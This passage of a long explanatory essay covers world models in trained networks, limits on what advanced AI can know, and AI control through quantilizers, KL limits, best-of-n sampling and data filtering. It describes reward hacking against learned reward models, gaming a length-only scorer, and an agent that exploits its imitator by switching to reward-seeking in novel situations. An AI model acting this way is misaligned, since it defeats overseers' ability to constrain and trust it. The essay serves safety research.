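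The newer study doesn't fully settle the matter, because Liu and colleagues decoded the forces and ellipses but didn't edit them, so they haven't shown that the networks use them. Their networks also had a simpler law to learn, because their simulations kept the sun's mass fixed, while the earlier team varied it.

### Boards inside networks trained only on moves

The method of decoding a world and then editing it became well known through the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules.

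The network's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't just memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% after the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

The researchers then trained small neural networks to decode the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. In the best layer, these decoders were wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of decoder was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, which is still much better than always guessing that the square is empty. Even random layers preserve some information about the moves, so a decoder's accuracy means little without such a comparison.

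To test whether the network used the encoded board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the decoder showed one disc in the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, although the moves in its input had not changed.

Simpler, linear decoders had failed in these experiments, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The linear decoders had failed because the earlier team used them to look for black and white discs. When the researchers looked for the current player's and opponent's discs, a linear decoder worked, and they could control the network's moves by adding simple vectors to its activations. A failed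 decoder may therefore only mean that researchers are looking for the wrong variable.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, got similar results with a network trained on real chess games, and could also edit its internal board. The network also estimated the players' skill, which helped it predict their moves because strong and weak players play differently. Adding a vector for high skill to its activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. The network had therefore been playing below its ability, because it was trained to predict moves rather than to win.

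In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

Behavioural tests of Othello networks have been less favourable. When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to output the whole board, the results often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seemed to keep only as much of the board as their original task required. In Vafa's earlier study, a network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on random games handled them almost perfectly. As with the taxis, the network trained on more varied data was more robust.

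These results don't necessarily contradict the successful edits. A network may encode the whole board and still rely mainly on the set of legal moves when it learns a new task. The taxi network encodes both the intersection and its legal turns. Each intersection has its own pattern, and intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns.

### Plans that researchers can find and change

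The Othello and taxi networks learned to continue sequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an agent that learned by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent's designers gave it no explicit model of the game.

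For each square of the board, the researchers trained decoders to predict whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first attempt was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

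They then altered the plan by editing the activations. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. The most effective edits made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 28% for random edits of similar strength. When the edits targeted a box's route instead of the agent's, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

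An agent with a single goal needs to know only the best action in each state, so the theorems don't require it to plan. But Sokoban has far too many possible layouts for a look-up table, and the experiment shows that the agent computes at least part of a plan. This plan predicts the results of the agent's future moves. The experiment doesn't show that the agent could predict the result of whatever action an experimenter chose. In the theorem on agents with many goals, an observer can recover predictions of that kind from the agent.

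Learned plans can also have a limited range. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) tested a Sokoban network on a level 40 squares wide. The network's internal plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, and it failed the level. After the researchers adjusted its weights so the plan could spread further, the network solved the level. It already had the procedure it needed, but training hadn't prepared it to use that procedure over such a distance.

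At least one chess network also looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the part of the program Leela Chess Zero that suggests a move directly from the position. On puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead, the researchers could decode the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. The activations on that move's target square also had an unusually large effect on the network's immediate choice.

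However, Leela can look ahead and still choose a wrong move. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), preferences it learned in training can override its look-ahead.

### From small networks to frontier systems

In a 2024 behavioural test, Vafa and colleagues gave large commercial language models clues about who was sitting where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed often differed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

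A year later, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on planetary orbits. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor. Such models are trained on a great deal of physics text, so they probably had trouble recognising that Newton's law applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models, though advanced when tested, are no longer at the frontier.

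Studies of a network's internals have mostly used much smaller systems. The Leela network has about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), and even the larger taxi network has only 1.5 billion. Larger networks could be more or less likely to contain general models of the world. They train on a far wider range of material, which by the logic of the theorems should favour such models. But they can also store many separate rules of thumb, so they have less need to compress what they learn into a single model.

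The worlds in these experiments are also unusually simple. Manhattan's streets and an Othello board have a finite list of states and exact rules, so researchers know what to decode and can check the results. Nobody has such a list for the world of an agent that writes software or negotiates by email. Such an agent can keep notes or run a simulation, and a search of its activations would miss any part of its model stored in a file.

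Evidence of planning is similarly limited. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the results from chess and Sokoban as "task-specific and horizon-bound", because each concerns a single game and a fixed number of steps ahead. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

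## What does the link say about what advanced AI will be able to do?

The link between steering and knowing lets us draw conclusions about a general-purpose AI agent without searching its activations for a world model. If the agent succeeds more often than any blind policy could, it must have information about the state. It can't use information it can't obtain. But an agent that knows very little may still have large effects, because a short password can open a channel for a million-bit message. Each inference is valid only under conditions that are hard to check outside a laboratory.

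### From success to knowledge

To infer what an agent knows from its success, an evaluator needs to know how the starting states vary, which outcomes count as success, how often the agent succeeds, and how well the best blind policy could do. These are easy to know when the evaluator creates the uncertainty. For example, the evaluator could hide a random 20-digit binary code on a test network and ask an agent to report it. A blind agent would have about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. An agent that reports it correctly 99% of the time must have at least 19.7 bits of information about it. But this doesn't show whether the agent could find anything on a different network.

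Now suppose the agent manages online shops. A blind policy is any plan somebody could write before seeing the shop, such as cutting every price by a tenth on Fridays. With ten possible actions an hour, there are 10⁷²⁰ such plans for a 30-day month. The evaluator can try only a few of them, and the best one tried may be much worse than the best plan overall.

This makes the agent seem to know more than it does. Suppose the agent meets its sales target in every shop, while the best plan the evaluator tried has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the target in any shop. The evaluator would conclude that the agent has at least log₂ 16 = 4 bits about each shop. But if an untried plan has a 1 in 2 chance, the agent may have only 1 bit. The algorithm that finds the best blind policy would prevent this mistake, but using it requires knowing the chance of success for every action in every state, which nobody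 knows for a real shop.

A blind policy can make sales perfectly predictable by closing the shop, like the agent in the umbrella example that always stays at home. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore implies nothing here.

Even with a correct baseline, much of what a forecaster wants to know remains unknown. The designer of the blind policy may understand retail perfectly and lack only information about the particular shop. An agent that outperforms this policy must have information about that shop, but it need not understand retail any better than the designer. An agent can also have the information and still fail, so a poor result doesn't show ignorance.

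An evaluator can test an agent's knowledge of the dynamics by taking away one of its actions. The Dovetail fellow who proved the theorem about goal distributions gives the example of an agent that reliably solves a Rubik's cube. The evaluator stops it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect, so an agent that understands the cube needs at most three times as many moves. If the agent gets stuck, it knew less about the cube than its earlier success suggested. This test doesn't require a blind baseline, but the evaluator must already know that there is another way to reach the goal.

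### What nobody can predict

The inference from ignorance to limits seems stronger, because physics makes some information unavailable to any agent. Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply this to AI in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They mainly argue that even an AI with unlimited memory and computing power could predict chaotic systems only for a short time, because these systems amplify small errors so quickly.

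Heninger (2023) works out an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table, and the player tries to launch it in the direction that will keep it there longest. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two disks is L.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance, d, when it reaches a disk. It then strikes the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a different way. This changes the direction in which the ball leaves by an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least:

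(2L/R) × d

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk. The player then can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting many more bounces than this, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

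As with the doubling rule, better instruments don't help much. A player who can place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces, and placing it with atomic precision would only double that number.

The weather is a more practical example. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days weather simulations are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate. Human behaviour may be another example. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If this makes some human behaviour unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. The essay presents this as a possibility because researchers don't know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether its chaos amplifies events as small as the movements of atoms.

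According to the essay, chaos still leaves many things predictable. For example, July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day next year. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, even the statistics change unpredictably.

### Steering without a long forecast

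The pinball calculation applies to a player who can't touch the ball after launching it. By the data-rate theorem, a machine that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need only a little more than log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information per bounce to keep it between the disks indefinitely.

Real players can't nudge the ball in mid-air, but they can avoid the chaos. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He concludes that chaos limits a player's ability. A critic replied in the online discussion of the pinball essay that this strategy refutes the conclusion, because a player who avoids the disks can keep scoring. A later reviewer repeated a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

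The critic also argued that speed, good predictions and strong actions can substitute for one another. A robot with a high-speed camera can win at rock-paper-scissors without modeling its opponent's mind, because it sees the opponent's hand take shape and responds in time. Fusion reactors hold extremely chaotic plasma in place with controllers that are fast rather than sophisticated. Others pointed out that an agent determined to get a high score could ignore the rules of the game, for example by dragging the ball around with a magnet.

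A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a similar point about AI systems that only answer questions. A user who wants a problem solved would ask such a system for a plan that works however the unpredictable parts turn out, rather than for a prediction of those parts. For example, a farmer who irrigates the fields doesn't need to know which days it will rain.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to the argument from chaos on the grounds that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. To show that an AI could do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity worth exploiting. According to the post, there is no good reason to assume this, especially since most people expect human science to keep progressing.

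Heninger's calculation is right about the ball, but the critics are right that it doesn't limit what a player can achieve. Chaos limits an agent only if the agent must commit long before the outcome, can't correct its course, and has no way to reach its goal that avoids the chaotic part. For example, these conditions hold for someone who must choose the date of an outdoor wedding a year ahead and can't hire a tent. The limits that chaos sets are also the same for everyone. As another commenter pointed out, an AI competing with people only has to do better than they do.

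### How much a little data can reveal

Chaos concerns information that no one can get, but an agent may also be limited because it has seen too little. People disagree about how far intelligence can make up for scarce data, the subject of Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where people of Einstein's ability are common, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. After about a month and a half, the flickers add up to 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by then scientists have worked out much of the physics of the universe they came from.

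Yudkowsky concludes that people use evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The claim rests on a limit from probability theory, which is that a yes-or-no observation can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty such observations can therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a thousand could pick out one from 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Physical laws can be described briefly. Some readers estimated that a program for general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. A single photograph contains millions of bits. Other readers replied that the AI would also need to infer that it was seeing through a camera on a planet with apples, which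 takes far more description than the law.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argues that most of the bits in the video would be the wrong ones. The first few frames might show that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that they accelerate as they fall. After that, each extra frame adds very little, because it shows the same thing again.

Nothing in the video shows that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. An AI that saw the apples fall side by side would have no reason to suspect that they attract each other. To explain the fall by gravity, it would have to suppose that a body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view lay just out of sight. A force from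 the ground, or a camera in an accelerating spaceship, would also explain the video.

Physicists built equipment to get the evidence they needed. Henry Cavendish used a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance, shielded from the wind, to measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory. In an early test of general relativity, astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse to see whether the sun bent their light by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that includes neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

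Yudkowsky and titotal agree on the mathematics. *That Alien Message* notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. They disagree partly about what it means to consider a hypothesis. A mathematician could write down general relativity as one of countless possible laws without ever seeing an apple. But to use it, for example to correct the clocks of navigation satellites, an agent needs evidence that this law is true rather than its rivals, and the video can't supply that evidence however well the agent reasons.

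titotal grants that no real AI would be limited to two or three frames. An AI that has read the scientific literature has the results of centuries of experiments, including Cavendish's. For such a system, Yudkowsky's point has more force, because the literature may support conclusions that nobody has drawn yet. But having the data doesn't ensure that a learner finds the law, as the transformer that predicted planetary orbits without learning gravity shows.

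### Will experiments slow AI down?

An AI that has learned all it can from the existing evidence needs new experiments, and these take time however fast it thinks. In the pinball discussion, one participant argued that this rules out most scenarios in which an AI suddenly gains enormous power. They gave the example of a deadly new virus, which would take a great many laboratory experiments to design. Another replied that people designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing, manufacturing and approving it then took a year or more.

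The vaccine supports both sides. Designing it was quick because researchers had spent decades learning how to make cells produce a chosen protein, but testing it was slow because nobody could deduce from that knowledge how well it would work in people.

Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose that exactly one of about a million compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that each test takes a month. A laboratory that tests compounds one at a time needs about half a million tests on average. But if mixing the compounds doesn't alter their effects, the laboratory can number them in binary and test just 20 mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the working compound's number, which is 1 if the mixture kills the bacterium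 and 0 if it doesn't.

Any design needs at least 20 yes-or-no results to guarantee an answer, because each result can at most halve the possibilities. But the laboratory can run all 20 tests at once, so it has its answer in a month instead of thousands of years. An AI that designed experiments well could speed up science a great deal in this way, but it couldn't make the bacteria grow faster. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, they have to run one after another, and each takes a month.

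The strength of the bottleneck therefore depends on how many experiments must be done one after another and how long each takes, not just on how many bits are missing. These factors vary by field, so the argument can't support a general forecast that AI progress will be slow.

### Small secrets with large effects

Even if we could reliably estimate that an agent knows little, it might still be able to do a lot. In the password game, knowing fifty bits unlocks a million, and many valuable pieces of knowledge outside such games are also short.

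Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of Einstein's equation E = mc², which takes a few characters to write and implies that a gram of matter corresponds to 90 trillion joules. The equation alone didn't let anyone release that energy. It mattered because people could add to it. It gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity, and they learned how to release the energy only after they had worked out the structure of the atomic nucleus.

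Whether a larger effect requires more knowledge depends on how the world is arranged. To open a thousand safes with independent 20-bit codes, a burglar needs 20,000 bits of information. If one 20-bit master code opens them all, the burglar needs only 20. A forecaster who knew that the burglar had 20 bits, but didn't know about the master code, could underestimate the damage a thousandfold.

How a test is scored is another short secret, because an agent that learns it may be able to raise its score on every task. For example, if a program marks answers only by their length, an agent that learns this can score highly without solving anything. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that an agent knows about the task, since it may reflect knowledge of the scorer instead.

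The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard they are to find. An agent that can check each binary digit of a 50-bit password separately can find the password in 50 checks, while one that can only test whole passwords needs about 560 trillion guesses on average to learn the same 50 bits.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics is an extreme case because it requires almost no information about the state of the world. The axioms determine whether a statement follows from them, so there is no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, and an agent with unlimited computing power could find every provable theorem without observing anything. Real mathematicians are limited by their time and skill in searching for proofs, which the theorems about entropy and mutual information don't measure.

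Limiting what an AI can observe therefore barely limits the mathematics it can do. In chemistry or medicine, it also needs facts that it can't work out by thinking alone, such as how a particular drug affects the liver. Software is in between. A program's behaviour follows from its code and inputs, so an AI can test most changes in seconds, but it can't deduce what the users want.

AI's recent rapid progress in mathematics is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence. Computers can check formal proofs automatically, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train on and to grade. The progress may be due as much to this automatic feedback as to the fact that mathematics doesn't require new observations. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to expect the same pace in a field where each answer requires a month-long experiment.

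Researchers can test how well AI systems gather information for themselves. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes an attempt to test whether models can uncover hidden rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. Because the testers invent the rules, a model can't have read about them, and the testers know exactly what it had to learn. The evaluator had the same advantage with the hidden code. Both tests also have the same drawback, which is that real laboratories contain unknowns that nobody put there.

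### Can theory forecast what AI will do?

Few of these arguments yield a number a forecaster could use. Newton's laws let people calculate the path of a cannonball, but Dovetail thinks theorems about agents are unlikely to be useful in this way. It hopes instead for results that show what is possible, as E = mc² did, or what isn't worth trying.

Dovetail's example of something not worth trying is forecasting the weather a month ahead. Many people might suspect that the weather is too chaotic for this, but researchers can combine chaos theory with measurements of the atmosphere to calculate how fast the errors grow, which gives a much stronger reason not to attempt it. Dovetail also hopes for qualitative results, such as a proof that some kind of outcome becomes exponentially less likely as another quantity grows. Programmers use results like this when they avoid an algorithm whose running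 time grows too quickly, without working out how many seconds it would take.

In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail bets that much of what makes an AI system safe or dangerous depends on general properties, such as how strongly it optimises and whether it optimises only within a limited domain. It also bets that mathematics can reveal these properties more efficiently than experiments on existing models, and that engineers will be able to apply the conclusions. These bets are unproven. Dovetail notes, for example, that no theorem yet settles what happens when a powerful optimiser has a slightly wrong goal, although many researchers' views about AI risk depend on the answer.

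Altair defends this way of working in *Agent foundations*. He argues that experiments on current models wouldn't help with his questions, because those models don't display the kind of agency he wants to understand. He compares his field to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before general-purpose computers existed. He also points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and explosions mostly right.

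In a long reply to the essay, one critic objects that people remember the few pieces of mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't, and that computation may have been unusually easy to define. The critic also asks why anyone should trust a theory of agents to describe the first really powerful AI systems if it applies neither to people nor to existing AI systems. Another critic compared the field to string theory, which is also very hard to test.

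Altair replied that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but doesn't have one yet and may need several more years. A third participant reported one small success. He had predicted, from a theoretical idea about learning, that language models would be fairly good at continuing the output of random programs without special training, and he said they apparently are.

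The pinball debate shows why the critics' demand is reasonable. Nobody found a serious error in the calculation, but it was about predicting a ball, while the conclusion was about winning a game. A theorem about AI could go wrong in the same way if its definition of success, or its list of possible actions, doesn't match the system that people build. Researchers can find such mismatches only by comparing the theorem with real systems. For example, they could test whether a theory can predict, before a taxi network is trained, which streets the network will leave out of its map.

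## Can AI be controlled by limiting its information or its optimisation power?

If steering the world takes optimisation power and information, people might control an AI by limiting either one. They could also learn more about the AI, because overseers are controllers too, and the same theorems apply to them.

### Choosing at random among the best actions

In 2016 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that optimises only up to a fixed limit. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. When q is 1, the agent imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the best action.

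MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, a maximiser will choose it. Human traders rarely make such plans, so a quantilizer that draws from their plans will rarely choose one.

How rarely depends on q. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so for every action:

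Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a cost that the utility function ignores, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows the cost function.

We can state the limit in bits. With the trusted distribution as the baseline, every action in the best fraction q scores at least log₂(1/q) bits on Yudkowsky's measure, so ten bits correspond to q = 1/1,024. If the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a ten-bit quantilizer has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance. At 20 bits, the limit is above 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

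Some distributions reach the limit exactly. Suppose one in a thousand of a person's possible actions is a cheat, and cheating scores higher than any honest action. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 then cheats 1% of the time, and one with q = 1/1,000 always cheats.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose that 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but five of them have a true reward of zero. An agent that divides its time evenly among all 100 earns a true reward of at least 0.855 on average, while one that seeks the highest displayed reward may settle in one of the five. But if those five show the highest rewards, raising the 0.9 cut-off too far would leave the agent with only them. The paper notes that its guarantees depend heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

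### What the trusted distribution has to provide

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people cause a disaster once in a thousand tries, a ten-bit quantilizer may cause one every time.

Ten bits is also a modest amount of optimisation. If the trusted distribution describes how a person spends a working day, the best 1/1,024 of it is roughly that person's best working day in four years. A plan with a thousand steps, each the better of two options, may take a thousand bits. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and one reason for concern is that increases in probability multiply across choices. An agent that makes ten separate choices with q = 1/10 can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely as the person would.

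In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey examined what happens when the utility function also overlooks benefits. If the overlooked benefits and costs can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. The person's actions might look harmless on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden costs, and the fraction of those actions that the utility function ranks highest might have only the costs.

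Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its true score depended on hopping forward without falling. In all three games, agents that maximised the misleading reward did badly on the true score, and quantilizers did better. But only one quantilizer, in the hopping game, did substantially better than imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, and one of these was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. The tests therefore support using quantilizers to protect against misleading rewards, but give little evidence that they can outperform people.

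It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for difficult tasks. In a discussion of a proposal for risk-averse AI published by Forethought, one of the proposal's authors called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Best-of-n and KL limits

Developers of language models already use best-of-n sampling, a method closely related to the quantilizer. A model writes n answers to the same question, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

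To find how far this moves the model from its usual behaviour, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has probability density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this density. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the divergence is:

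ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits. Researchers often treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper limit. For example, if a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, the best of 64 answers is almost certain to be the preferred one, but the divergence is only 1 bit.

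Because the density never exceeds n, best-of-n can multiply expected harm by at most n. Best-of-64 therefore has the same worst case as a quantilizer with q = 1/64, although its divergence is at most 4.6 bits and the quantilizer's is 6. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the formula to a family of divergences that can give more weight to large increases in probability. As this weight grows, the limit for best-of-64 rises from 4.6 bits towards 6.

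Developers can also limit KL divergence during training. The usual method maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller β lets the trained model move further from the original.

A KL limit protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer with the same number of bits. Suppose the original model causes a disaster in one answer out of a million. With a KL limit of 10 bits, the new model could cause one in up to 55% of its answers, while a 10-bit quantilizer would limit the chance to about one in a thousand. The KL limit allows this because KL divergence is an average. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes about 20 bits, so making it happen about half the time takes only about 10.

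### Optimising for a learned reward

The scoring program is usually a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgments which answers they prefer. Strong optimisation tends to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgments and optimised against those. The fixed model's score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell.

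Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root and add a limit that depends on the amount of data. Suppose that the true quality of the original model's answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL divergence in nats, and let m be the average number of answers that people have compared and that suit a given question. The average improvement in true quality is then at most:

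σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + m))

K alone gives a limit of 2.5 standard deviations for the best of 64 draws. Even with perfect scoring, the best of 64 draws from a bell curve is only about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

The second term limits how much optimisation people's judgments can support. If people have compared 600 suitable answers (m = 600), ln(1 + m) is 6.4 nats, or 9.2 bits, and increasing the divergence further doesn't raise the limit. Each extra bit of useful optimisation requires about double the number of judged answers. In this model, useful optimisation is limited by information about the goal, and an AI can't make up for a lack of that information by knowing more about the world.

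Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But it concerns average quality, so a developer who follows it could still occasionally get very harmful answers.

Developers can also look for the peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward has at most one peak as n grows, and gives a method for stopping there. The method needs a sample of answers with their true scores, which people may be unable to provide for tasks they can't judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of such methods. But the true reward can have at most one peak and never decline. If the reward model makes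 no mistakes, for example, a larger n never makes the true reward worse.

A model can get much worse even when its reported divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, although its KL divergence was only about 0.007. By the end of training, its answers to a larger test were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before.

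If 0.007 nats were the divergence for a whole answer, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in the accuracy of randomly sampled answers to 6 percentage points. The figure is therefore probably an average per token (a word or part of one), which would add up to about 2 nats over 300 tokens.

### Imitating someone trustworthy

Developers rarely have the trusted distribution itself. They usually have a model that has learned to imitate trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to such a model doesn't ensure that the agent behaves like those people.

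The problem is that KL divergence is not symmetric. Training penalises the imitation much less for giving a small probability to something people never do than for giving a low probability to something they do. Suppose an engineer would never delete the backups, but the imitation gives this a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the engineer.

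An agent can exploit such errors most easily in new situations. Suppose the engineer has never worked through a total power cut. One hypothesis is that the engineer would behave as usual during one. Another is that the engineer would behave as usual until the first total power cut, and from then on do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit the past equally well. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, an ideal imitator that weights hypotheses by simplicity gives it at least 1/2^Δ as much weight as the first. The agent can therefore wait for a power cut and then switch to maximising its reward, while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to at most about Δ bits.

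More training data rules out such a switch only for events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL limit therefore hardly grows with the amount of data.

The proof assumes an ideal imitator that nobody could build, so the paper also reports an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. In each conversation, an agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Its KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, because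 after those, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose Mixtral's own teaching over this agent's 89% of the time.

A limit of 10 nats should exclude behaviour that people show in fewer than about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. Their result also explains why a limit per token can mislead, since an agent can use many nats once to switch to a new pattern and then almost none to keep following it.

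One proposed alternative is a more cautious imitator. It considers every hypothesis about the trusted person that remains reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation might have to ask for help often.

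### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Another approach is to keep an AI from learning how to do certain kinds of harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models whose weights anyone can download and change. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of them.

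Their filter looked for words on a list taken from scientific papers. Its strictest form discarded every document with at least two of these words, which was 8.4% of the main training data. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small neural network, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. When they rated each possible answer to a biothreat question separately, they did no better than chance. The questions cover related facts that are harmless in themselves, so the test doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

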